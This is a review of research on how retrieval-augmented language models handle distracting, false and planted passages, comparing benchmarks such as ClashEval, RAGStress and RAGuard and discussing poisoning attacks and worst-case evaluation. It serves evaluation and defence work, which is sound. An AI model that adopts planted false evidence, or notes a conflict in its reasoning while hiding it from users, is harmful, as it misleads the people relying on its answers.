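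Jin and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these explanations. They gave three models one gold passage and a growing number of passages without the answer, in random order. Passages retrieved by e5 did more harm than those retrieved by BM25, and random passages did the least. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with distracting ones, so testing it only with random passages would have overstated its robustness.

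The labels in this experiment are not fully reliable, because Jin and colleagues discarded a passage only if it contained the reference answer word for word. One of their examples asks when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, and the reference answer is "Till September". They label a BM25 passage "Not Related" even though it supports this answer, saying that the wet season ends in September and that south-west winds bring heavy rain. One example cannot show how common such errors are, but if they are more frequent with one retriever than another, they would distort the comparison.

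The harm done by each additional distractor is less clear. In *NanoKnow* (2026), increasing the number of distractors from one to four lowered the accuracy of a small model, nanochat, from 44.7% to 37.8% when the answer passage was far from the question. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) studied much longer prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They kept one gold passage and a fixed prompt length, and replaced filler with distractors, having used GPT-4o-mini to remove any that contained the answer, even in other words. In one typical case, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total drop in performance.

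Their explanation is that passages compete for a fixed amount of attention. If p is the share of distractors that are hard, the attention on the gold passage is roughly

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a and b are the pull that filler and hard distractors would each have if they made up all of the distractors, and c is the pull of the remaining text. In Llama-3.1-8B, b was about 340 times as large as a. At p = 0.1, the hard distractors therefore account for about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors, and adding more changes little.

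At this length, however, 10% of the text is about 100 passages. The experiment shows that removing distractors from a very long prompt helps little unless almost all of them are removed, but it gives little evidence about the difference between one distractor and four. When Gao and colleagues removed passages without replacing them, removing distractors helped no more than removing random passages until hardly any distractors were left, and most of the benefit came from shortening the prompt.

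### Position: is the middle still a weak spot?

Many models make better use of evidence at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". *The Cost of Context* (2026) attributes it to two features of the architecture. Each word can draw only on earlier words, which favours the beginning, and the way positions are encoded weakens links between distant words, which favours the end. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to training on a mixture of tasks, some of which require recalling early information and others recent information. Architecture and training could both contribute.

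The effect of the answer's position has become much smaller. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a loss of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. They gave newer models 20 documents and placed the one containing the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the very small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, 2.1 points is about ten answers, and chance alone will produce some gap between the best and worst of five results. Most models still did worse when the answer was in the middle, however, and DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points. Letting DeepSeek's models reason before answering reduced the differences between positions.

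The 19 other documents were random, so the test doesn't show what happens when a hard distractor occupies a favoured position. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B and five passages. A hard distractor's distracting effect was 36–44% at the beginning or end and 28–34% in the middle. Accuracy was 80.8% when the relevant passage came first and only weak distractors followed. It fell to 75.1% with a hard distractor in the middle and to 72.9% with one at the end, next to the question.

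In a real search, the relevant passages and the worst distractors both tend to rank near the top. More than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results from the neural retrievers. Moving the highest-ranked passages to the best positions therefore gives both kinds more influence on the answer, and in this study no ordering of the top five results did significantly better than shuffling them. Jin and colleagues had reported clear gains from putting the top results at both ends of the prompt when there were many passages, but negligible gains when there were few, so the two studies are compatible.

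The pattern also depends on the model and the material. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested questions about images, keeping the distractors and their order fixed, and found that models mainly favoured the beginning.

### Mixture: the same dose, different results

Real search results usually contain several kinds of unhelpful text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, built a benchmark in which experimenters can set the proportion of each kind. It has 7,468 questions that need one fact and 3,925 that need several. Its names for the four kinds of noise are easy to misread:

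| Name in the benchmark | How the researchers made it | Closest usual type |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting | Gold passage with key names or facts replaced | False |
| Low quality | Related text with false details, little content or broken formatting | False or damaged |
| Inconsequential | Paragraphs near the gold passage, checked by GPT-4 for the answer | Distracting |
| Irrelevant | Passages from pages for other questions | Random |

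Every prompt has ten passages. At a dose of 0% all ten support the answer, since GPT-4 wrote paraphrases of the gold passage to make up the number. GPT-4 also graded the replies, with partial credit. These are the scores out of 100 on the one-fact questions, with all four kinds of noise mixed:

| Model | 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
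| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.9 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.3 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 41.2 |

When given only noisy passages, all three models did worse than with no passages. Qwen2.5-72B abstained on 45.3% of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B abstained on only 5.9% and mostly gave wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe 50% noise as a critical threshold beyond which performance collapses. Gao and colleagues instead found that most of the loss came when noise was first added. Much of this difference comes from the experimental designs. In *Magic Mushroom*, as in RGB, each noisy passage replaces a good one, so at 50% the model still has five versions of the evidence. Gao and colleagues' prompts never had more than one. The threshold may therefore reflect the number of remaining gold passages more than a general tolerance for noise.

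The effect also depends on the kind of noise. When Zhang and colleagues used one kind at a time, false passages hurt performance the most and random ones the least. With every kind except false passages, performance fell steeply only when about 90% of the passages were noise, leaving a single gold passage. The mixed prompts did worse, partly because they included false passages.

The clearest evidence comes from four mixtures of passages meant to imitate search results for different subjects. Two of the mixtures were each 30% gold passages, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.8 on one and 75.2 on the other. The best remedy also differed between them. CRAG, a method meant to reduce the effect of noise, raised the first score to 54.8 but lowered the second to 65.1.

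### What a benchmark should report about its distractors

A score of 70% "with distractors" could come from almost any of these designs. To interpret it, readers need to know which retriever and reranker supplied the passages and at what ranks. If a language model wrote the passages, readers need to know what instructions it received and whether each passage suggests a wrong answer. For example, Lee and colleagues asked for text that made a problem harder without changing its answer, which a model can write with or without suggesting a wrong answer.

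Builders should also explain how they checked for hidden answers, and have people review a sample to estimate how many remain. If they chose passages for their distracting effect, they should name the model that produced the scores and say whether it is also being tested.

To measure how much distraction a prompt contains, a study needs to count both the distracting passages and the gold passages still in the prompt. Adding four distractors to a gold passage is a different test from replacing gold passages with four distractors. The position of each kind of passage and the total length also matter. A control prompt with the same number of weak distractors would show how much of the performance loss comes from extra text.

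Finally, a benchmark can record which wrong answer each distractor suggests. In the medical benchmark in *EXCISE* (2026), every distractor is written to favour a particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the Nobel example, this record would show whether a model took "Gurnah" from the 2021 report or answered with a name that isn't in the passage, such as "Kazuo Ishiguro".

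## How much damage do false passages do, and when does a model resist them?

A false passage can mislead a model that reads it correctly, because the mistake is in the text, whereas a distracting passage misleads a model that misreads it. To avoid the error in a false passage, the model needs something to compare the passage with, such as parametric knowledge, another passage or a tool for checking facts. Most experiments have tested parametric knowledge, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers made the passages.

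### From swapped names to coherent evidence

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5, a Google model that generates an answer from a question and a passage. They kept the questions it answered correctly with the original passage, then replaced the answer in each passage with a different one. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

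Longpre and colleagues counted this as an error. Facts change after training, so they wanted a model that follows its passage. Their measure, the memorization ratio, is

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(planted))

where the two terms are the shares of replies that give the original and the planted answer. If 20% of replies are "Germany" and 50% are "Taiwan", M is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The remaining 30% drops out of the formula, although such replies were common. After reading that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

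On questions similar to those in training, M rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Implausible swaps also raised M, and the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time when the program replaced a number or date with a name. But adding swapped passages to the training data cut M from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions, so resistance depends on how developers train a model as well as on the facts it has memorized.

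Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that false passages made by swapping one name for another were too easy to reject. When one such passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They therefore asked each model for its answer and a background text supporting it, then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer. They used an entailment model to check that each text supported its answer, and dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

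The models mostly kept their answers when given passages with swapped names, but not when given the coherent passages. With two coherent passages and no others, M was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

These figures of more than 90% show how readily models follow a coherent passage, whether it is true or false. They don't measure how often the passages misled the models, because Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly. ChatGPT had got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right. When a model answered that Martin Ransohoff had produced the film *The Cardinal*, for example, the conflicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

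When the prompt had one passage for each answer, GPT-4's M rose to 65.4%, and it was still 50.3% when two passages contradicted its answer and one supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Style may also have contributed, because each model had written its own supporting passage, and *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found that models favour their own text. Passage order had a large effect on some models, such as Llama2-7B, whose M was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

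### How wrong the passage is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how the size of an error affects whether a model adopts it. They collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that gives the answer. They multiplied most numerical answers by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, moved dates by up to a century, and gave names and places a slight, a significant and a comical alteration. For example, "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

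The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the reverse. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false one | Gave neither | Followed a true document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
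| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

The last column is needed because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly in the first column but fail in the last. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o followed true documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted false answers nearly twice as often. Llama 3 adopted fewer false answers than GPT-4o but replaced more of its correct answers, because it often gave a third answer that was neither its original answer nor the document's.

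The paper's summary gives a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o, half the adoption rates in the table. These lower figures appear to be the number of adopted answers divided by all cases, including those where the document was right. The table's rates are the ones to compare with other studies of false passages.

Models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from the truth. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine, while the true figure was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg.

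Some of the comical alterations may have revealed the right answer. GPT-4o first answered that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. When the document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered "Simferopol", which is correct. Since this was not its earlier answer, the altered name probably helped it guess the real one. *ClashEval* counts this as a case in which the model did not prefer the document.

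### How sure the model was beforehand

Wu, Wu and Zou also measured prior confidence, the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. The higher this was, the less often the model followed the document. The slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45 across the datasets and the models whose token probabilities were available. At those slopes, a model that was certain of its answer would follow the document about 10 to 45 percentage points less often than one with no confidence.

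The evidence that a model's confidence affects its resistance to false passages is weaker than the evidence that the size of the error does. The researchers tested errors of different sizes on the same question, but they could not set the model's confidence. Questions that a model answers confidently may differ from other questions in other ways, such as how well known the subject is.

A simple correction compares the model's confidence percentiles with and without the document and keeps the answer with the higher one. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. If the rates are doubled to match the table, the model's adoption of false answers fell from about 61% to 21%, but its rate of keeping a wrong answer despite a true document rose from about 4% to 17%. By these figures, when only the model or only the document is right, the correction is worthwhile only if the document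 is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Documents in a well-kept collection would probably be wrong less often than that.

Adding four related documents to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's adoption rate from 58.2% to 38.3%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 28.7% to 23.7%. Related pages may repeat the true value, so the models could have been comparing sources instead of relying more on memory. GPT-4 also followed documents less often under a prompt that allowed it to use its own judgement than under one that required strict adherence.

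*ClashEval* varies the document and measures confidence in the answer, but some passages may be more persuasive whatever entity they describe, and models may be easier to mislead about some entities than others. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) scores these two effects separately. A passage's persuasion score measures how far it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, and an entity's susceptibility score measures how far those probabilities shift across different passages. Both scores can detect when a passage makes a model less confident in its answer without changing it.

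### Plausible errors and newer models

The models in *ClashEval* date from 2024, but plausible errors still mislead current models. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on exam questions in health, psychology and economics. They used only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly in at least 80% of repeated attempts. For each question, a language model chose the wrong option that people were most likely to mistake for the truth, and a second model wrote a document supporting that option.

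One question describes a young man with a stab wound whose symptoms call for draining blood from around the heart. The false document instead recommends draining the space around the lungs, and explains away his normal breath sounds, which are evidence against that treatment.

In a multiple-choice test with an encyclopedia-style version of each document, the models usually chose the false answer. They were much more likely to resist the invented evidence from FaithEval, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Only about a third of replies mentioned a conflict, and those that did were much more likely to give the right answer. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user.

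The same pattern appeared when Luo and colleagues asked the models to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol. Models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The plausibility scores came from the models themselves, so the result may partly mean that models flag what they find implausible. Experts might rank the documents differently.

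Low confidence may not be a reliable warning that a passage has misled a model. T5 was less confident with a swapped passage than with the original in 64% to 74% of cases, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that a system could decline to answer when its confidence was low. But *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that misleading text made GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 more confident, even when only part of the retrieved text was misleading. That study used only questions the models had answered correctly closed-book.

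### When memory cannot help

A model has no reason to reject a false statement about something it could never have learned. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item. The prompt contained a record with a wrong code, and the model could answer "ABSTAIN". When told to inspect two records, one of which named the item, the model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the record was in a tool result and in all 60 when it was in ordinary text.

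These rates measure how often a model relies on a single unsupported record, and users often want it to do so. The rates also depend on the set-up. In an earlier version without the instruction to inspect both records, adoption was 14 of 24, then 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. Adding fields that marked the record as unchecked did not reduce adoption, which was 15 of 24.

In a separate run, the model could look up the true code with a checking tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. The instructions also invited the model to check, so the tool may not be the only cause. Still, a strong model can avoid every error in this setup even if it accepts almost any record under a different prompt.

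A second passage is a less dependable check. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents two contradictory passages and compared their scores with a control where both passages agreed with the truth. An agent running GPT-5 scored 3.2% with the contradictory passages and 58.4% in the control. The other agents with reported results also lost more than 30 points. If one of the contradictory passages named the reference answer, choosing between them at random would have scored about 50%, so a score near 3% suggests a cause besides confusion, such as a scoring rule that rejects replies naming both answers.

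### *RAGStress*: four kinds of damage to an answer key

*RAGStress*, from October 2026, compares different kinds of damage. Yang and colleagues gave 700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to five models under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 replies. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, made subtle, moderate and obvious versions of four kinds of corruption. According to the appendix, they work as follows:

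- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong option.
- Contradiction keeps the correct answer and adds a statement that another option is correct.
- A numeric typo changes a figure in the correct answer but keeps its letter.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences.

In the mixed condition, the search covers clean and corrupted documents together. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three severity levels where they apply.

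| Model | Closed-book | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Relevance poisoning | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
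| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

Every model did worse with factual corruption than with no documents. Yang and colleagues also conclude that closed-book accuracy does not predict robustness. In support of this, Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 closed-book but 45 points lower with factual corruption.

Their measure of damage, the drop from the clean score, makes Llama look the most vulnerable, with a loss of 71.4 points. But Llama could answer fewer than half of the questions on its own, so for most of them it had no basis for rejecting the false document. Dividing the score under factual corruption by the closed-book score gives a rough upper limit on how much of its own knowledge each model kept. The limit is 95% for Opus, 65% for DeepSeek R1, 64% for Llama, 60% for Sonnet and 36% for Qwen. By this measure, Qwen did much worse than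 the far smaller Llama. Some of the correct replies may be lucky guesses, so an exact figure would require comparing the replies question by question.

### What the documents still revealed

According to the paper's appendix, relevance poisoning only adds sentences to a document and leaves the correct answer in place. This explains why Llama scored between 89.1% and 96.7%, depending on severity, compared with 42.3% closed-book. The main text instead describes relevance poisoning as replacing the document's content with uninformative filler, so that a model can fall back on what it learned in training. If that were the case, Llama should have scored close to 42.3%.

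The small losses show that a few irrelevant sentences rarely stop a model from finding an answer in the same document, but not how models handle documents without the answer. Of the four kinds of corruption, only factual corruption removes the right answer, and it did the most damage to four of the five models.

Each document is also unusually easy to use because software made it from the exam question. It repeats the question, states that "the correct answer is" a particular letter, and lists the four options with an asterisk beside the right one. A score of 98.6–100% with clean documents therefore mostly measures the ability to copy a letter. Yang and colleagues observe that clean retrieval hides differences between models, but that may be less true of ordinary documents. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o scored 94.1% with correct documents and Llama 3 scored 80.5%.

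The asterisk could also weaken the effect of factual corruption. The appendix specifies the asterisk's position only for the clean version and says that factual corruption leaves the four options unchanged. If the asterisk stayed beside the original answer, the false document would still mark the right option. Inspecting a sample of the documents would show whether it did.

Numeric typos raise a similar problem, because some answers, such as a name or a legal principle, contain no number to alter. Yet the corpus has 182,546 documents, exactly 13 for each of the 14,042 exam questions, so every question must have three documents labelled as numeric typos. For questions without numbers, this condition may be almost the same as the clean one.

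The mixed condition is also milder than its share of corrupted documents, about 79% of those retrieved, suggests, because most kinds of corruption leave the right answer in place. Of the 13 versions of each document, seven support only the right option (counting typos, which keep its letter), three support two options, and three support only a wrong one, so a model that followed the majority would usually be right.

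Yang and colleagues are right that mixed accuracy does not measure accuracy in the worst condition, since every model scored far higher in the mixed test. But the published scores do not support their claim that treating the two as equivalent reverses the ranking of the systems. The models come in the same order whether they are ranked by mixed accuracy or by their lowest score in any condition: Opus, DeepSeek R1, Sonnet, Qwen and Llama.

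### The dip at moderate contradiction

Moderate contradictions did more harm than either subtle or obvious ones:

| Model | Subtle | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1 | 59.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9 | 35.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 23.1 | 33.9 |

Yang and colleagues are confident only about Sonnet's gap and say some of the others may be due to chance. With 700 questions per score, however, the margin of error for a difference between two scores is about five points. The gaps for DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Llama are all larger, so the dip is real for these documents.

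The dip may not hold for moderate contradictions in general. The subtle versions hedge and the obvious ones make bold claims, so a plain, confident statement might well be the most convincing. But all the models read the same documents, and each level was produced by one instruction to one generator. If the instruction for the moderate level happened to elicit clearer statements of the wrong answer, every model would show a dip. Using several differently worded instructions per level would help rule this out, but testing more questions would not.

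No one checked whether people would perceive the severity levels as intended. With factual corruption, severity changed no model's score by more than about three points. *ClashEval* found a clear effect of error size, but the size of a numerical error can be calculated. Claude 3 Haiku had only three wrong options to choose from, and for some questions none of them is obviously bad. A model that copies the stated letter would also be unaffected by how plausible the option is.

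Two of the tested models, Opus and Sonnet, come from the same developer as Claude 3 Haiku, which might make them more or less likely to accept the false passages Haiku generated. Any such effect doesn't seem uniform, since Opus scored 22.5 points higher than Sonnet with factual corruption. Repeating the test with passages from another company's model would show how much of the ranking depends on Haiku's style.

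The scoring may also have affected the results. The software takes the first A, B, C or D in a reply as the answer. A model that writes "B is wrong; the answer is C" gets no credit for correcting the document, and a reply that begins "According to" might count as an A. The near-perfect clean scores suggest that models usually began with the letter when the document was clear. They may have explained themselves more when they had no document or disagreed with it. This could partly explain why Opus 4.6 scored eight points lower closed-book than the older Sonnet 4.

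### The average case and the worst case

In all these experiments, the researchers made false passages without first checking whether they would mislead the tested models, although Luo and colleagues did select theirs for plausibility. The scores are therefore averages over passages of a certain kind, whereas an adversarial test uses text that someone selected or revised because it produces the wrong answer.

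Let c(q, d) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly with passage d, and 0 otherwise. For a set S of possible false passages,

average-case accuracy = mean over q of [mean over d in S of c(q, d)]

worst-case accuracy = mean over q of [minimum over d in S of c(q, d)]

Suppose each question has 20 false passages, and each passage has an independent 10% chance of misleading the model. Average-case accuracy is 90%. The chance that at least one of the 20 misleads the model is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, so worst-case accuracy is about 12%. Real outcomes would not be independent, because a model that gives the correct answer high probability may resist all 20, but the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy can still be large.

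In *RAGStress*, Yang and colleagues use "worst case" to mean the condition with the lowest average score. A search for harmful text could lower scores further, but it might not find the most harmful passage, so an attack's success rate is a lower bound on the possible damage. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker made and, as with hard distractors, on which model they used to select the text.

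In a test of a whole system, the planted text also has to reach the prompt:

P(adopted) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieved)

If a system retrieves the false text 50% of the time and the model then adopts it 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in 40% of cases. The success rate is the same if the system retrieves the text 80% of the time and the model adopts it 50% of the time. The overall rate therefore does not show whether the retriever or the model needs improvement. It is also not comparable with the results in *ClashEval*, where the false document is always in the prompt.

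Attack studies also make different assumptions about what else the search returns. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences because earlier work had not thoroughly assessed the practical threat. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), most existing attacks assume, often unrealistically, that planted texts can outnumber those with the correct answer in the search results. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 kept its own answer 8.9% of the time when both passages opposed it, and 91.0% when two passages supported it and one opposed it. A high success rate against a model that sees mostly planted text is therefore weak evidence of the effect of one false document among several true ones.

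## Do made-up corruptions predict behaviour with real search results?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided what was wrong with each passage. Yang and colleagues, for example, know what is false in each corrupted document because they used software to insert the errors, so a fall in accuracy has a fairly clear cause. Real search results can have several problems at once. A forum thread about the 2022 Nobel Prize might open with the wrong name, continue with a joke about another author and end with a correction. If a model then gives a wrong answer, the error, the joke, the thread's length or its age could be responsible. However, a real system might retrieve such a thread, whereas a passage with a swapped name may not resemble anything people publish.

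Test results also depend on the mixture of passages. In *Magic Mushroom*, two mixtures with the same share of gold passages gave very different scores, so a test can give misleading results even if each of its passages is realistic.

A test with made-up corruptions might predict how much accuracy a model will lose with real search results, or only which of two models will lose more. The second is easier to achieve and would still help a company choose between the models.

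### Reddit threads as evidence

*Worse than Zero-shot?* introduces RAGuard, a fact-checking dataset with a corpus of Reddit discussions. It uses misinformation written by people rather than generated, and labels each document as supporting, misleading or unrelated. Every RAG system tested did worse with potentially misleading documents than with no documents, while human annotators consistently did better.

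Doing worse than closed-book is a serious failure, because the system would do better without its search engine. This can happen even without misinformation. Fasolino tested a small Llama model on FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, and it scored 83.7% with no passages and 77.6% with clean retrieved ones. Models often already know the verdict on a well-known claim, so retrieved passages add little and can do harm in several ways. The fairest way to measure the damage from misleading threads is therefore to compare the results with those from supporting threads in the same prompt, as well as those from no threads.

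The way threads are labelled can also affect the results. If a builder labels a thread misleading because a language model reached the wrong verdict after reading it, a later finding that misleading threads mislead models would be partly true by construction, especially for models similar to the one used for labelling. Labels from people who compare each thread with the known facts, without seeing any model's reply, would avoid this circularity. The comparison with closed-book is less affected if each system receives whatever its search returns, because the score then depends on the verdict for the claim and not on the thread's label.

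The human result is a partial check on the labels. If people reach the right verdict from the same threads, the threads do not make a wrong verdict inevitable. The evidence would be stronger if the annotators had also judged the claims without threads, because the models' failure is a drop from their scores without threads.

The RAGuard paper describes it as the first benchmark of robustness to misleading retrieval. RGB tested false passages two years earlier, so the claim makes sense only for naturally occurring misinformation. Other datasets now address related problems. CONFACT, by Ge, Wu and colleagues, pairs questions with conflicting information from sources of varying credibility. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses long, contradictory web documents.

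When a model and a document conflict, using real documents can also change which one is right. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) points out that earlier work gave models synthetic documents that contradicted correct knowledge. Its own experiments test the conflict that retrieval is supposed to produce, using questions that the model gets wrong closed-book and real documents that contain the true answer.

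### Ordinary searches of Wikipedia

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on real search results, without writing or selecting any bad passages. They took 500 questions from each of three datasets, searched Wikipedia with a keyword method and a neural retriever, and gave the models the top 5 to 100 results. They presented each set of results in its original order, reversed and shuffled. Another language model judged the answers.

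They call a model robust if retrieval never makes its answer worse than no retrieval, more passages never make it worse than fewer, and the order of the passages makes no difference. Let f(q, k, o) be the score on question q with k passages in order o, and f(q, 0) the closed-book score. A bracketed condition counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The three measures are then

no-degradation rate = mean over q, k, o of [f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)]

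size robustness = mean over q, k, o of [f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every smaller number of passages j]

order robustness = mean over q, k of (1 − 2 × standard deviation of f(q, k, o) across the orders)

The second measure leaves out k = 5, because the experiment had no smaller number to compare it with.

All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call this robustness surprisingly high compared with results from synthetic tests. They advise builders not to worry much about the number or order of passages.

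These percentages are easy to misread, because a model that always answers wrongly would score 100% on all three. Retrieval cannot make its answers worse, and reordering the passages does not change its score. For questions scored as right or wrong, the no-degradation rate falls only when a model answers correctly without passages and wrongly with them. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly without passages and has a no-degradation rate of 90%. Retrieval makes it fail on 10% of all questions, which is 20% of those it could answer without passages.

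Surprisingly, Llama 3 8B was more robust than the 70B version, mainly because of its higher no-degradation rate. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model having answered more questions correctly without retrieval, which left it with more correct answers to lose. Dividing each model's losses by its closed-book score would make the two easier to compare.

Order robustness is a stricter measure. If one of the three orders changes whether an answer is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.47 and the question scores only 0.06 for that number of passages. An order robustness of 90% therefore means reordering the passages changed the result in roughly one case in nine. The average accuracy for each order was still similar, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

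Gains and losses also offset each other when the researchers added passages. Accuracy generally rose for most models, but some individual answers changed from right to wrong. Mistral-Large beat o3-mini without retrieval, but with passages it scored below both o3-mini and its own closed-book result. It did worse with passages than without them on about 14% of the questions. Some of these changes may be judging errors, since two candidate judges agreed on only 93% of a sample of 2,000 answers.

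### Why the two kinds of test seem to disagree

Much of the contrast with synthetic noise comes from the choice of baseline. Most synthetic tests compare noisy passages with clean ones, while the no-degradation rate compares retrieval with no retrieval. A model that scores 40% closed-book, 95% with clean passages and 75% with noisy ones has lost 20 points relative to clean passages but gained 35 relative to closed-book. In *Magic Mushroom*, all three models with scores above still did better than closed-book when 90% of the passages were noise. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that imperfect retrieval usually beats none.

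The results do disagree on false passages, which pushed models far below their closed-book scores in RGB and *RAGStress*. But Wikipedia seldom contains a fluent article that names the wrong author as a Nobel Prize winner. Cao and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks with planted falsehoods, so their results are no evidence that a model would withstand them. RAGuard's results point in the opposite direction from theirs, although both studies use natural text. An obvious possible cause is that RAGuard uses text from Reddit, while Cao and colleagues use Wikipedia.

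Tests with real searches can also give conflicting results. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added passages from a strong neural retriever, but fell much less with keyword search. Cao and colleagues average results across the two kinds of retriever in their main findings, which could hide a fall with one of them. The two studies also used different models and different neural retrievers, so the conflict may have other causes.

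Earlier researchers had made models more robust to synthetic noise, in the form of inserted passages, by having them select the relevant text before answering. A similar method failed to help with real search results. Cao and colleagues suspect that real searches return distractors that are harder to recognise. Robustness can still be high overall, because a real search may also return several passages that contain the answer. Giving the model its own closed-book answer as a draft raised robustness, but seemed to limit the best accuracy the model could reach.

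### Harmful health pages, written by people and by software

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They gave the same models natural and generated falsehoods on the same health questions, which came from two collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The 2020 collection has 22 usable questions about COVID-19 treatments, and the 2021 collection has 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy.

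Human assessors had already judged the web documents for usefulness, correctness and credibility. A helpful document agrees with the medical consensus and a harmful one contradicts it. These labels do not depend on whether the tested models failed, so this is a cleaner test of natural misinformation than one that bases its labels on a model's mistakes.

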